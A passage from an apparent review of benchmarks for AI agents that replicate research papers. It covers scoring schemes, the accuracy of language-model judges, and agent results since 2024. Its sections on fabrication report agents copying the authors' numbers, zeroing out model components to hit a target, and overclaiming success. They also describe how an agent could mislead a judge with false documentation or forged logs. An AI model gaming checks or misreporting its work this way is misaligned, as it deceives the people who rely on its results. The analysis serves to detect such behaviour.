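The drawback of partial credit is that the same middling score can reflect very different results. With the scaffold that kept it from stopping early, o1 averaged 24.4% overall but 0.0% on Result Match. Another agent could get about the same overall score by reproducing five of the 20 papers perfectly and failing completely on the rest. The second agent would be much more useful to someone checking whether a paper's results hold up.

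Partial credit also adds up scores for steps that depend on one another. If an agent correctly builds nine parts of an experiment but lets test data leak into training in the tenth, it can earn most of the credit for an experiment with no valid result. PaperBench lists each requirement after the ones it depends on, but doesn't record exactly which ones those are. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could record these dependencies.

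The number of leaves can also make scores look more precise than they are. A single crash can fail every Execution and Result Match leaf for a paper, so 8,316 leaves provide far less information than 8,316 independent tests would. The number of papers, 20, is a better guide to how much the average score might change if different papers were chosen.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark covering several scientific disciplines, reports the average partial score across its 93 tasks and the share of tasks on which an agent scores above 0.9. The second measure rules out most half-finished work, but an agent can still score above 0.9 without reproducing the main result if the rubric gives that result less than 10% of the weight. Reporting the Result Match score separately, as Starace and colleagues do in an appendix, avoids this problem.

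Partial credit can also apply within a single requirement. In SA-Bench, Hu and colleagues score each claim about a paper's implementation. Besides the scores of 1, 0.25 and 0 described earlier, they give 0.75 for a minor deviation and 0.5 if a material part is missing. Agents got some credit for 61% of the claims, but the mean score across all claims was 0.221, so the claims that got credit averaged about 0.36. Most of this partly correct code would presumably fail a PaperBench leaf.

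SA-Bench gives all its claims equal weight. More than a third concern numerical settings, so copying a learning rate from the paper can count as much as building an entire baseline. Since agents did worst on the larger components, giving these more weight would have lowered their scores.

### Grading code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev is a version of the benchmark that keeps only the Code Development leaves and doesn't involve running the code. Agents don't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues also expect agents could work for half as long, which would halve the cost of running them.

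On average, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The line that best fits the two sets of scores, which had the correlation of 0.48 mentioned earlier, is:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

On this line, a gain of 10 points on Code-Dev corresponds to a gain of 4.5 points on the full benchmark. Better code would add about that much even if no more experiments ran or matched the paper, because Code Development leaves make up roughly half of the full score. This overlap makes some correlation between the two scores inevitable, so the figure of 0.48 probably overstates how well code quality predicts whether the experiments will work.

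Developers of newer systems still use Code-Dev. For example, *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a "PaperBench score" that averages Code-Dev results over the 20 papers. This score is not comparable with one from the full benchmark.

Starace and colleagues also tried to make grading cheaper without giving up the results. They merged everything below a certain depth of the tree into a single requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. In one example, cutting the tree at the third level made grading ten times cheaper and changed the score only slightly. They describe the method as experimental because it sometimes graded poorly. It also requires the judge to weigh many details at once, which the small leaves were meant to avoid.

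### RECLAIM's scale from 0 to 10

Salunkhe and colleagues do not add up points for separate parts of a paper. In RECLAIM, the grader gives the whole attempt a score based on how close it came to the target result and how sound the evidence is:

| Score | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Met the target with sound evidence and at most minor flaws | Reproduced |
| 7 | Came very close, for example by running the authors' own code and landing just outside the tolerance | Partial |
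| 6 | Measured the right quantity properly but clearly missed the target | Partial |
| 5 | Had to reconstruct the evaluation, ran all of it and honestly reported a different result | Not reproduced |
| 4 | Ran something substantially different, or an unchecked rewrite of the method | Not reproduced |
| 3 | Ran out of resources with the right experiment under way | Not reproduced |
| 2 | Ran code that failed before the experiment was under way, or did the wrong task | Not reproduced |
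| 1 | Left no evidence that code ran, without misrepresenting this | Unverifiable |
| 0 | Seriously misrepresented the work, for example by copying a number from the paper | Disqualified |

On this scale, Agent A from the worked example would score about 2 and Agent B could score 8 or more. Writing more code does not make up for missing the target.

At the Retrain tier, agents differed much more in how often they reached at least a partial result (a score of 6 or more) than in how often they reproduced the target. Counting only successes would have hidden most of the difference between strong and weak agents.

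The average can also hide differences. At the Run tier, Muse Spark 1.2 had a slightly higher average than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (5.47 against 5.29) but reproduced fewer papers (9 against 14). Neither gap is large enough to rank the two agents reliably, but the choice of measure can change which one comes first.

Averaging also treats the steps on the scale as equal. Moving from 2 to 4 raises the average as much as moving from 6 to 8, though only the second change turns a failure into a reproduction. The scores mix ability with honesty, because the grader gave 55 runs a zero for breaches of integrity. An agent that did most of an experiment and then copied the final number therefore ranks below one that did nothing. The penalty is sensible if people will rely on the agent's reports, but it makes the average harder to interpret as a measure of skill.

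### Can language models write the rubrics?

PaperBench's rubrics take people a long time to write, so a language model that could write them would make much larger benchmarks possible. Starace and colleagues tried this and found that models such as o1 were very good at explaining and summarising papers but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Machine-written rubrics were also difficult to correct because of their complexity.

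In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) converted rubrics to a checklist format and had two language models generate their own versions in four ways. They then compared the generated rubrics with the reference rubrics by how similar the requirements were in meaning and how closely the resulting scores agreed.

The more elaborate ways of generating rubrics substantially improved the agreement between scores, and the best came close to the human baseline, but similarity in meaning improved less. A generated rubric may therefore list different requirements and still give much the same scores. However, the generated rubrics tended to be too detailed, produced scores that were too high, and adapted poorly to papers from different areas. The agents' ranking would not change if every score were too high by the same amount, but the scores could not be compared with those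 from human-written rubrics.

Hu and colleagues combined the two approaches for SA-Bench. Language models drafted the claims, and people reviewed every one, rejecting about 17% and revising many more. Some drafts presented details of earlier methods as part of the paper's own contribution, or a reported result as something to implement. Others split one component into fragments that nobody could implement separately.

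Splitting components too finely does more harm in SA-Bench than in PaperBench. SA-Bench has no weights, so a component that the model splits into five claims counts five times. In PaperBench's trees, the five fragments would share the original component's weight.

Results from outside replication are less encouraging. In *RubricBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge answers to more general requests, the best judges were right just under 60% of the time when they wrote their own rubrics. With human-written rubrics, accuracy reached about 85%. Rubrics may be easier to write for replication because a paper states much of what an agent has to do, while people making general requests often leave their criteria unstated.

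Some researchers already use machine-written rubrics to train agents. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for each task, and a judge scores every criterion between 0 and 1. The average score is the training signal. The judge grades each attempt three times to reduce random variation. The agent never sees the rubric, which makes it harder for the agent to learn to satisfy the criteria without replicating the paper.

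## Language models as judges of replication attempts

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. Starace and colleagues usually had each agent try all 20 papers three times, so even at ten hours per attempt, grading a single agent would take an expert 600 hours. They used a language model as the judge instead, and RECLAIM and SA-Bench later did the same. An agent's score on these benchmarks therefore also depends on how often the judge is wrong.

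### How PaperBench's judge works

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, grades each leaf requirement separately, in four steps:

1. A program picks out the files that the judge may see for that type of leaf, such as source code for a Code Development leaf or output files for a Result Match leaf.
2. If these files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), the model gets all of them. If not, it ranks them by relevance to the requirement and gets only the top ten, or fewer if ten are still too long.
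3. The model reads the files together with the paper, the addenda, the requirement and the related requirements that come before it in the rubric. It describes what a correct solution would look like, then gives a verdict with reasons.
4. GPT-4o converts the answer into a 0 or a 1.

Judging takes about 50 million tokens (word fragments) of input per attempt, or roughly 120,000 per leaf. The ten-file limit can cause mistakes, because the judge never receives the code for a requirement if the model ranks the file containing it eleventh or lower.

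### Testing the judge against people

To measure SimpleJudge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The team wrote the replications from scratch or by modifying the authors' code, graded every leaf by hand, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the human ones. The other measures concern passes:

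precision = correct passes ÷ all passes the judge gave

recall = correct passes ÷ all requirements that people passed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A lenient judge tends to have high recall and low precision, while a strict judge tends to have the reverse. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Model used as judge | Cost per paper | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
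|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The team chose o3-mini as the judge because o1 cost more than twelve times as much and was only slightly better. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

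The o3-mini judge was best on Result Match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, followed by Execution (0.82) and Code Development (0.72). Comparing a number in a log with one in a paper is easier than deciding whether code implements a method correctly. But the judge was therefore least reliable on Code Development leaves, where the agents of early 2025 earned nearly all their credit.

### How errors change a score

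Suppose an attempt truly satisfies 100 of 1,000 equally weighted requirements, or 10%. The judge wrongly fails 20% of the satisfied requirements and wrongly passes 10% of the others. It passes 80 of the 100 that deserve it and 90 of the 900 that don't, so it reports a score of 17%. For any true score, this judge reports:

reported score = 0.8 × true score + 0.1 × (1 − true score) = 0.1 + 0.7 × true score

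| True score | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 100% | 80% |

Low scores come out too high because the judge has many failures to pass by mistake and few successes to miss. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true score of one third, and scores above that come out too low.

Accuracy hides this problem. The judge in the example grades 89% of the requirements correctly, yet more than half of its passes are wrong, and its F1 is only 0.59. A judge that marked every requirement as failed would be right 90% of the time. The same thing happens with real data. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines a set of proofs of which experts passed 21.6%, so a judge that rejected every proof would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time.

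If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every agent, their scores stay in the right order but move closer together. In the example, a true gap of 10 points becomes 7. The order can change if the error rates differ. Suppose a second agent truly satisfies only 8% of the requirements but writes plausible-looking code, so the judge wrongly passes 15% of its failures. The second agent then scores 20% and ranks above the agent that truly satisfies 10%.

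PaperBench's scores suggest that the judge's error rate differs between agents. If the judge passed 10% of failed requirements in every attempt, no agent could average much below 10%. Yet o3-mini averaged 2.6% as an agent and GPT-4o 4.1%, so the judge must have wrongly passed very few requirements in their attempts. A judge has little to pass by mistake when an attempt contains little code. Inflated scores are probably a bigger problem for agents that write a lot of code that doesn't quite work.

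Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In the example:

true score = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10

However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of error rates to different models can bias the comparison. The correction would lower the second agent's 20% to about 15% and widen its false lead from 3 points to nearly 5.

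### Judges that check the evidence

RECLAIM's judge, which Salunkhe and colleagues call an auditor, is an agent. It uses Claude Sonnet 5 and has up to 25 rounds in which to open files, run short commands and write its own scripts for tracing numbers and recomputing metrics. It also checks whether the agent being judged used the right data and settings. An ordinary program then turns the auditor's score into a verdict and overrules some contradictory judgments. For example, it rejects a high score if the auditor also reports no evidence that any code ran.

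These checks matter because agents are poor judges of their own work. RECLAIM's agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 was 0.82, measured against their verdicts on whether each paper was reproduced. PaperBench's F1 of 0.83 is almost the same, but it measures judgments of small requirements within five attempts, where a few mistakes in either direction can cancel out in the final score. In RECLAIM, the auditor gives one verdict on a whole attempt, so each mistake changes the number of reproductions by one.

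Random verdicts get an F1 of 0.49 on JudgeEval, but if 18% of RECLAIM runs are successful, a judge that passed half of them at random would get about 0.27. RECLAIM's auditor is therefore further above chance than the JudgeEval judge, although their F1 scores are similar.

F1 doesn't show whether the auditor was too lenient or too strict. The auditor passed 73 runs, and an F1 of 0.82 is consistent with human graders passing as few as 51 or as many as 105. The reproduction rate by human standards could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 26%, compared with the auditor's 18%. Reporting precision and recall separately would show in which direction the auditor erred, and by how much.

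### How reliable are the human grades?

Only one person graded each run, so a disagreement between the auditor and the grader could be the grader's mistake. If the human graders wrongly failed 10% of the true reproductions and wrongly passed 5% of the other runs, an auditor that made no mistakes would get an F1 of only about 0.85. RECLAIM's 0.82 could be close to the best possible result or well short of it, and a second human grader for each run would help to show which.

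People disagree about such items. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, two reviewers independently graded the same 852 items and agreed on 763, or 89.6%. A single verdict from a language model matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) put more work into the human labels. Two groups of people separately labelled 2,458 requirements, each paired with a research report or the record of a coding agent's run. The groups agreed on 90.4%, and the team settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours.

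The team then tested 18 language models on these labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge passes satisfied requirements and how often it fails unsatisfied ones. Random guessing gives 50%, and the judge in the worked example would get 85%.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length of the text to judge | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
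| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7% | GPT-5.4, 89.4% |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as people, although the comparison slightly favours the people because wherever the two groups agreed, their shared answer counted as correct. Still, at a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as a gap of about 8.

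Replication is probably harder to judge than these results suggest. Many of the coding requirements concern whether the agent followed instructions, such as a project's rules, rather than whether it implemented a method correctly. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. Only 145 of the coding requirements were unsatisfied, whereas most requirements go unsatisfied in replication attempts.

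The study supports SimpleJudge's practice of grading each leaf separately. Every model became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when it had to check four or five requirements about a coding run at once. A majority vote over three to five verdicts from the same model helped, but further votes added little because they repeated the model's consistent mistakes.

### What happens when the judge changes

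PaperBench's main scores all come from one judge, o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Several 2026 studies of other tasks graded the same work with more than one judge, and their results give some idea of how much PaperBench's scores might change with a different judge.

Scores often change a lot when the judge changes. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from another model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests how well models follow instructions, average scores for the same answers differed by 7 points between the strictest and most lenient of three judges. Only 1.8 points separated Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 4.6, so switching judges between two evaluations could easily look like progress.

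The disagreements also tend to run in one direction. *ARE-bench* (2026) compares verdicts from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 9,874 items from research tasks. They agreed on 93%. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were items that Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed, which is 37% of all the items DeepSeek failed. This had a limited effect on the overall pass rate, which was 82% with DeepSeek and 88% with Qwen, because most items passed. It could have a much larger effect on scores in replication tasks, where most items fail.

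*Beyond fabrication* (2026) concerns errors in papers written by AI research agents. The original judge passed 6 of 30 papers on one of the benchmark's main checks, and a second judge passed 12. Both judges ranked the three developers' agents in the same order. Each judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded a paper again, so the difference in pass rates came from their standards rather than chance.

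Rankings do not always stay the same when the judge changes. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers, in which the share judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82% depending on the judge. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests replication in the social and behavioural sciences, scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 correlated at only 0.40. These judges may have agreed less because their decisions were broader or more graded than passing or failing a single leaf.

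Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), two judges each matched people's conclusions in 22 of 23 comparisons between systems, but both got the same one wrong, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the error. Peng and colleagues found less overlap among three leading models, which shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding runs.

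### Variation between gradings

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same attempt, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Starace and colleagues list this as a limitation of their judge. The effect is small over many items. When Peng and colleagues repeated their test on coding runs, a model's overall score typically varied by about one point or less.

The risk is greater when a single verdict can decide the result. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant item passes. If a submission satisfies 20 items and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, it will reject the submission a third of the time. PaperBench's weighted average is much less sensitive to single mistakes. RECLAIM's pass mark of 8 out of 10 is more sensitive, because a one-point change can decide whether a paper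 counts as reproduced.

### Do judges favour their own model?

A model acting as a judge might favor its own work or that of related models, which is called self-preference. This could have affected PaperBench, where o3-mini was both the judge and one of the agents. But o3-mini gave itself the lowest average score of the six models in the main test and gave the highest to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a rival company. A large bias is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still exist. RECLAIM largely avoids the issue because its auditor is a Claude model and none of its four agents is.

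More direct tests regrade the same work with judges from different companies. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on building financial spreadsheets, an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 trailed one using GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points when a GPT model was the judge and by 11.6 points when Fable 5.1 was the judge. *EvoWeb* (2026), on web programming, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth when it was the judge and third under two judges from other companies. Both benchmarks grade long pieces of work by agents, though not replications, and neither shows the expected bias of judges towards their own work.

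### Attempts written to persuade the judge

SimpleJudge sees the agent's documentation when it grades every type of leaf, and an agent could use that documentation to describe steps its code doesn't perform. It could also fill the code with comments that make an incomplete method look finished. Running the script on a fresh machine doesn't protect against this for Code Development leaves, because the judge grades those without seeing the log or the outputs. Starace and colleagues did not test their judge on attempts designed to mislead it, and they say they can't rule out loopholes.

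In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, the judge was instructed not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work. RECLAIM's auditor has similar instructions and can check claims against the files. But the agent can edit those files, including the automatic log of its commands, and Salunkhe and colleagues built no check to detect changes. The auditor might notice if the log conflicted with the saved outputs, but it would have more trouble detecting a forgery in which everything matched. Comparing the log with a second copy kept where the agent can't reach it would expose such a forgery.

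Persuasion may become a bigger problem as developers train agents on judges' scores. Such training rewards any work the judge passes, even when the judge is wrong, so an agent could learn to make the kinds of errors the judge tends to miss. An F1 score measured on attempts from before the training would then overstate the judge's reliability on the trained agent's work.

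## Fabricated results and shortcuts

The answer to a replication task is usually printed in the paper. RECLAIM's instructions also include the target number. An agent whose experiment fails can therefore report a number that looks right.

A fabricated result is a reported number or figure that no experiment run by the agent produced. A shortcut is a way of earning credit without doing the experiment that the task is meant to test. The invented paper on wrong labels, in which 40% of the labels are wrong and the new method reaches 78% accuracy, can illustrate both, along with an honest practice that is easily confused with them:

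| Kind of report | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated result | Training crashes, and the agent reports an accuracy of 77.6% anyway |
| Copied published number | The agent reports the paper's 78% as its own measurement |
| Use of forbidden code | The task requires new code, but the agent runs the authors' code and measures 78.1% |
| Proxy experiment presented as the real one | The agent corrupts 10% of the labels, measures 78% and reports this as the result for 40% |
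| Honest scaled-down run | The agent trains on a tenth of the images, measures 64% and states that it reduced the experiment |

A copied number is also a fabricated result, but it always matches the target, so checking the number alone will never catch it. An agent that uses forbidden code has made a real measurement, which may support the paper's claim, but it has not shown that it can build the method itself. What counts as cheating depends on the task, since RECLAIM encourages agents to run released code.

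A proxy experiment and an honest scaled-down run may use the same code and differ only in what the agent reports. MiniMax-M2.7 tested SemCoT on 200 problems instead of the 300 the paper specifies and disclosed the reduction. RECLAIM's auditor recorded only a minor flag.

Salunkhe and colleagues let agents use a paper's released code, data and weights, but the agent's own run must produce the outputs behind the final number. A score calculated from predictions released with the paper would be the same even if the paper were wrong. An agent that submits such a score and says where it came from can get up to 4 out of 10, because the instructions tell agents to use precomputed files. If it presents the score as its own measurement, it gets zero.

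### How often agents misreport

Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 PaperBench runs (1.5%) for using forbidden sources. That count is a minimum, because their monitor searched only for the addresses on each paper's blacklist. It also doesn't cover invented numbers.

RECLAIM's auditor looks for a wider range of problems and rates the severity of each. A low-severity flag might record a disclosed patch to the code, while a medium-severity flag marks a departure that weakens the evidence. A high-severity flag means the reported number does not come from the experiment it is supposed to represent, and a single one sets the score to zero. Of the 375 runs the auditor graded, 55 (15%) got a zero for integrity breaches.

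Plain copying was less common. In nine of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent ran the right experiment, missed the target and reported a passing number from the authors' files instead of its own. Four of these attempts were by MiniMax-M2.7, three by Muse Spark 1.2 and one by each of the other agents.

More often, agents ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong artifact. This was the main failure in 84 attempts, although the auditor did not treat all of them as breaches of integrity. One breach involved Neural Block Linearization, a method that speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention blocks with a simpler calculation. The paper reports that the model generates text 1.20 times as fast. When MiniMax-M2.7's faithful version fell short of that speedup, the agent made the attention blocks return zeros. This takes even less computation than the paper's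 method, so the resulting speed is not evidence about the method. The agent admitted the difference in its report, but the auditor still disqualified the run because the agent gave this number in place of the real result.

Agents also had to state at the end of a run whether they had reproduced the result, and they gave a readable answer in 359 runs. They claimed success in 128, and the auditor rejected at least 63 of those claims (49%). At most 19 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's claims, 10 of MiniMax-M2.7's and 36 of the other two agents' can have been correct, for a total of 65. Subtracting the 73 confirmed successes from the 128 claims would give too low a count of false claims, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer successes than it had.

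DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at least eight successes that it did not claim. Some of these may be runs without a readable answer, and the auditor also makes mistakes. Still, the errors in both directions suggest that agents often misjudge their results, which is a different problem from deliberately exaggerating them.

### Shortcuts in CORE-Bench

The questions in CORE-Bench are about the output of a paper's code, so an agent can't always copy the answers from the paper. But Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of the 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks, an agent could get the answer from existing files with little or no work.

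For one question, an agent must count the methodological counter-arguments that the original researchers gave after a failed replication. A data file supplied with the task marks each of these arguments, so the agent can count the marked rows without running the analysis. For another question, the agent must give the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting software assigns colours in a standard order, so the agent can guess the label without drawing the plot.

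Nadgir and colleagues left a task unchanged if an agent ran only the code needed for the answer and computed it correctly. But they removed tasks in which agents took the answer from an existing file, even if an agent had also run the paper's code correctly.

The 20 tasks allowed a shortcut, but agents did not necessarily take one every time. Shortcuts also can't explain most of the high scores on CORE-Bench, because the best agents still solved nearly all the tasks in the corrected version.

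### Systems that write whole papers

Fabrication is also a problem for systems that choose a research question, run experiments and write a paper. Unlike a replication task, this work usually has no published result for the system to copy. A reviewer also has no published result to check the new one against, so an invented result may be harder to notice.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks taken from machine learning workshops. The paper reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in 80% of cases. Often the code failed to run and the agent supplied results anyway.

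That percentage is a poor estimate of how often agents invent numbers. Chen and colleagues tested experimentation on only ten hand-picked tasks with one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An invalid result can also come from a badly designed experiment that the agent really ran.

More recent evidence comes from MLReplicate (2026), by Gaddipati and colleagues, which Salunkhe and colleagues summarise. Despite its name, it grades 45 papers written by six autonomous research systems. An automated review accepted ten. When people reviewed those ten, 59% of their reviews identified claims that were invented or lacked support. This is a percentage of reviews, so it doesn't show how many of the papers had such claims. Some unsupported claims may exaggerate real results, and MLReplicate can't distinguish these from invented results because it doesn't validate the experiments behind the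 papers.

### What the defences catch

AutoExperiment deletes the paper's numerical results so that agents can't copy them. But this also stops agents from checking their work against the published numbers, as researchers do and as the successful agents in RECLAIM often did. Deleting the results also doesn't prevent copying if the model remembers them from training.

PaperBench leaves the numbers in the paper and reruns the submitted code to expose results that an agent typed in by hand. But the rerun confirms only that the code outputs a number, so someone still has to read the code to check whether a real experiment produced it. The rerun also can't show who wrote the code. PaperBench relies on a monitor for that, but the monitor can miss copies of the original authors' code at unlisted web addresses and can't detect code that the model has memorised. Blocking internet access would stop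 agents from downloading the authors' code, but it would also stop them from downloading the datasets they need.

When RECLAIM's auditor traces a number to its source, it also checks whether the number appears as a constant in the code and whether the result files date from the run. If the task is to show that one method beats another, the auditor makes the same checks on the baseline. Otherwise, an agent could appear to succeed without running the baseline, or by running a damaged version of it.

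Tracing a reported number back to its source is only as reliable as the records, which the agent can edit. A number can also trace clearly to a run of the wrong experiment, which an auditor will notice only by understanding the paper as well as the logs.

Disqualification is meant to remove the benefit of a false report, and RECLAIM's instructions tell agents that an honest failure is better than an unsupported success. Whether the scores support this depends on how many false reports the auditor catches. Suppose an undetected false success earns 8 points and a detected one earns nothing:

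average score for a false report = 8 × (1 − chance of detection)

An agent that could honestly earn 6 points for a near miss would score higher on average by misreporting unless the chance of detection were above 25%. If it could honestly earn only 2 points, the chance would have to be above 75%. If developers look only at the share of papers reproduced, the penalty has no effect, because a disqualified run and an honest failure both count as zero reproductions. These incentives matter most if developers train agents on the scores.

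Reading the logs of agents' runs can reveal problems that a benchmark's designers did not expect. Nadgir and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches these logs for behaviour described in a written rubric. They checked whether the agent had in fact done the work correctly on failed tasks, whether it had skipped the reproduction or the final calculation on passed tasks, and whether the answer was available in an existing file on all tasks.

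People then read the logs of every failed task and every task that the tool had flagged. This sometimes cleared the agents. In one task, several agents' answers had been marked wrong, but their logs showed no mistake. The team's first three runs of the paper's code had agreed, but after two more runs they found that its output varied.

Log analysis can still miss shortcuts. Rubric writers have to know what to look for, and some problems appear only in particular runs. The language model can also misread a log, and Nadgir and colleagues describe manual reading only for failed or flagged tasks, so a shortcut in an unflagged success could go unnoticed.

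### Intent, error or habit

A false report could be deliberate, a mistake, or a habit the model learned in training. Examples in RECLAIM's logs suggest different explanations.

Qwen3.6-27B's report on TTPL, a method for finding short routes, looks like a mistake. The paper's script could not switch off an optional component. The target, without the component, was a gap of 3.25% from the best route, but the agent measured 2.86%, exactly the figure the paper gives with the component on. Just after identifying the bug, the agent wrote that it was running the version without the component, and it later reported success. The auditor gave the run 6 points, treating the result as a real measurement of the wrong version.

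Software can also mislead an agent. MiniMax-M2.7's first SemCoT run crashed, but the program returned a success exit code. The agent found the error in the log and started again. If it had relied on the exit code alone, it could have reported in good faith that the experiment was complete.

The nine runs in which agents replaced their own result with a number from the authors' files are harder to explain as mistakes, because the agent had both numbers and reported the one that passed. That does not prove an intent to deceive. An agent may treat the authors' file as more reliable, and if its report names the file, nobody is misled. The logs don't always help settle the question, since those of Muse Spark 1.2 contain only a one-line summary at each step instead of its reasoning.

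Training could also produce false reports without any intent to deceive. If developers rewarded a model for reports that looked successful, it might learn to end tasks with a claim of success whatever had happened. Under the same instructions, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed far too many successes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash too few. This difference could reflect a trained habit, or MiniMax-M2.7 could be worse at judging its own work.

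The explanation doesn't change whether a paper counts as reproduced, since a false report provides no valid result in any of the three cases. It does affect how to score the attempt and how far to trust the agent elsewhere:

- **Intent** justifies a zero, and it is a reason to check the agent's other reports more closely, including those that look sound.
- **Error** is a limit on the agent's ability. The score should reflect the experiment that the agent actually ran, as it did for TTPL.
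- **Habit** should make false reports fairly predictable for a given model. Evaluators could measure their frequency, but would have to measure it again after further training.

RECLAIM's average score combines all three with the agents' research skill. The average over the 400 attempts was 4.17, but it would have been 4.72 if the 55 disqualified runs had each received 4 points, the most common grade. Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by reporting both the share of papers reproduced and the share of claimed successes that were false.

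## What agents have scored since 2024

PaperBench gives the most useful record of how well agents reimplement papers, because OpenAI kept testing new models on it. The best agent in the main test of April 2025 averaged 21.0%. By December, one of OpenAI's models had scored more than 40%, but on a smaller set of papers. Results from tests published in 2026 range from 14% to 100%, largely because the tests use such different definitions of success.

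### PaperBench in April 2025

Starace and colleagues first ran six models in BasicAgent, a simple scaffold that lets the model end its run at any time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% over the 20 papers and o1 averaged 13.2%. The other four scored between 2.6% (o3-mini) and 6.0% (DeepSeek-R1). The team also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not finish because of Anthropic's rate limits.

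None of the models planned how to use the twelve hours, and all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early. The team therefore built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and uses different prompts. With this scaffold, o1 rose to 24.4% and o3-mini to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. Because IterativeAgent made both changes at once, the results don't show how much each mattered. Starace and colleagues think that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop but kept the original prompts.

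Extra time helped much less. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 scored 26.0%, a gain of 1.6 points.

### The human baseline

For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers, working only on papers they felt confident about replicating. They had one GPU each, usually the same model as the agents', and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and continued only the best one. The recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

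On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The team left out the fourth paper because work on it ended after 24 hours. o1 led in the early hours, when it quickly wrote a lot of code and the people were perhaps still studying the paper. Its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

The comparison sets the people's best of three attempts against o1's average over three runs, which favours the people. If attempts at the same paper vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will be about 8.5 points above the average. A typical participant would then have scored about 33%, still ahead of o1. The comparison covers only three papers, so the size of the human lead is very uncertain.

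### Scores in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's later scores come from PaperBench-10, a subset of ten papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data. For the main results, the agent can't browse the web. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser, scored about the same as its earlier model o3. Browsing made no difference, although the papers' original code was online. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored higher than any of its earlier models.

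OpenAI's system cards show these scores in charts. Mowshowitz (2025), in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, lists them as 24% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and then that GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than both.

| Model | Date | Papers | Version | Scaffold | Time limit | Judge | Score |
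|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
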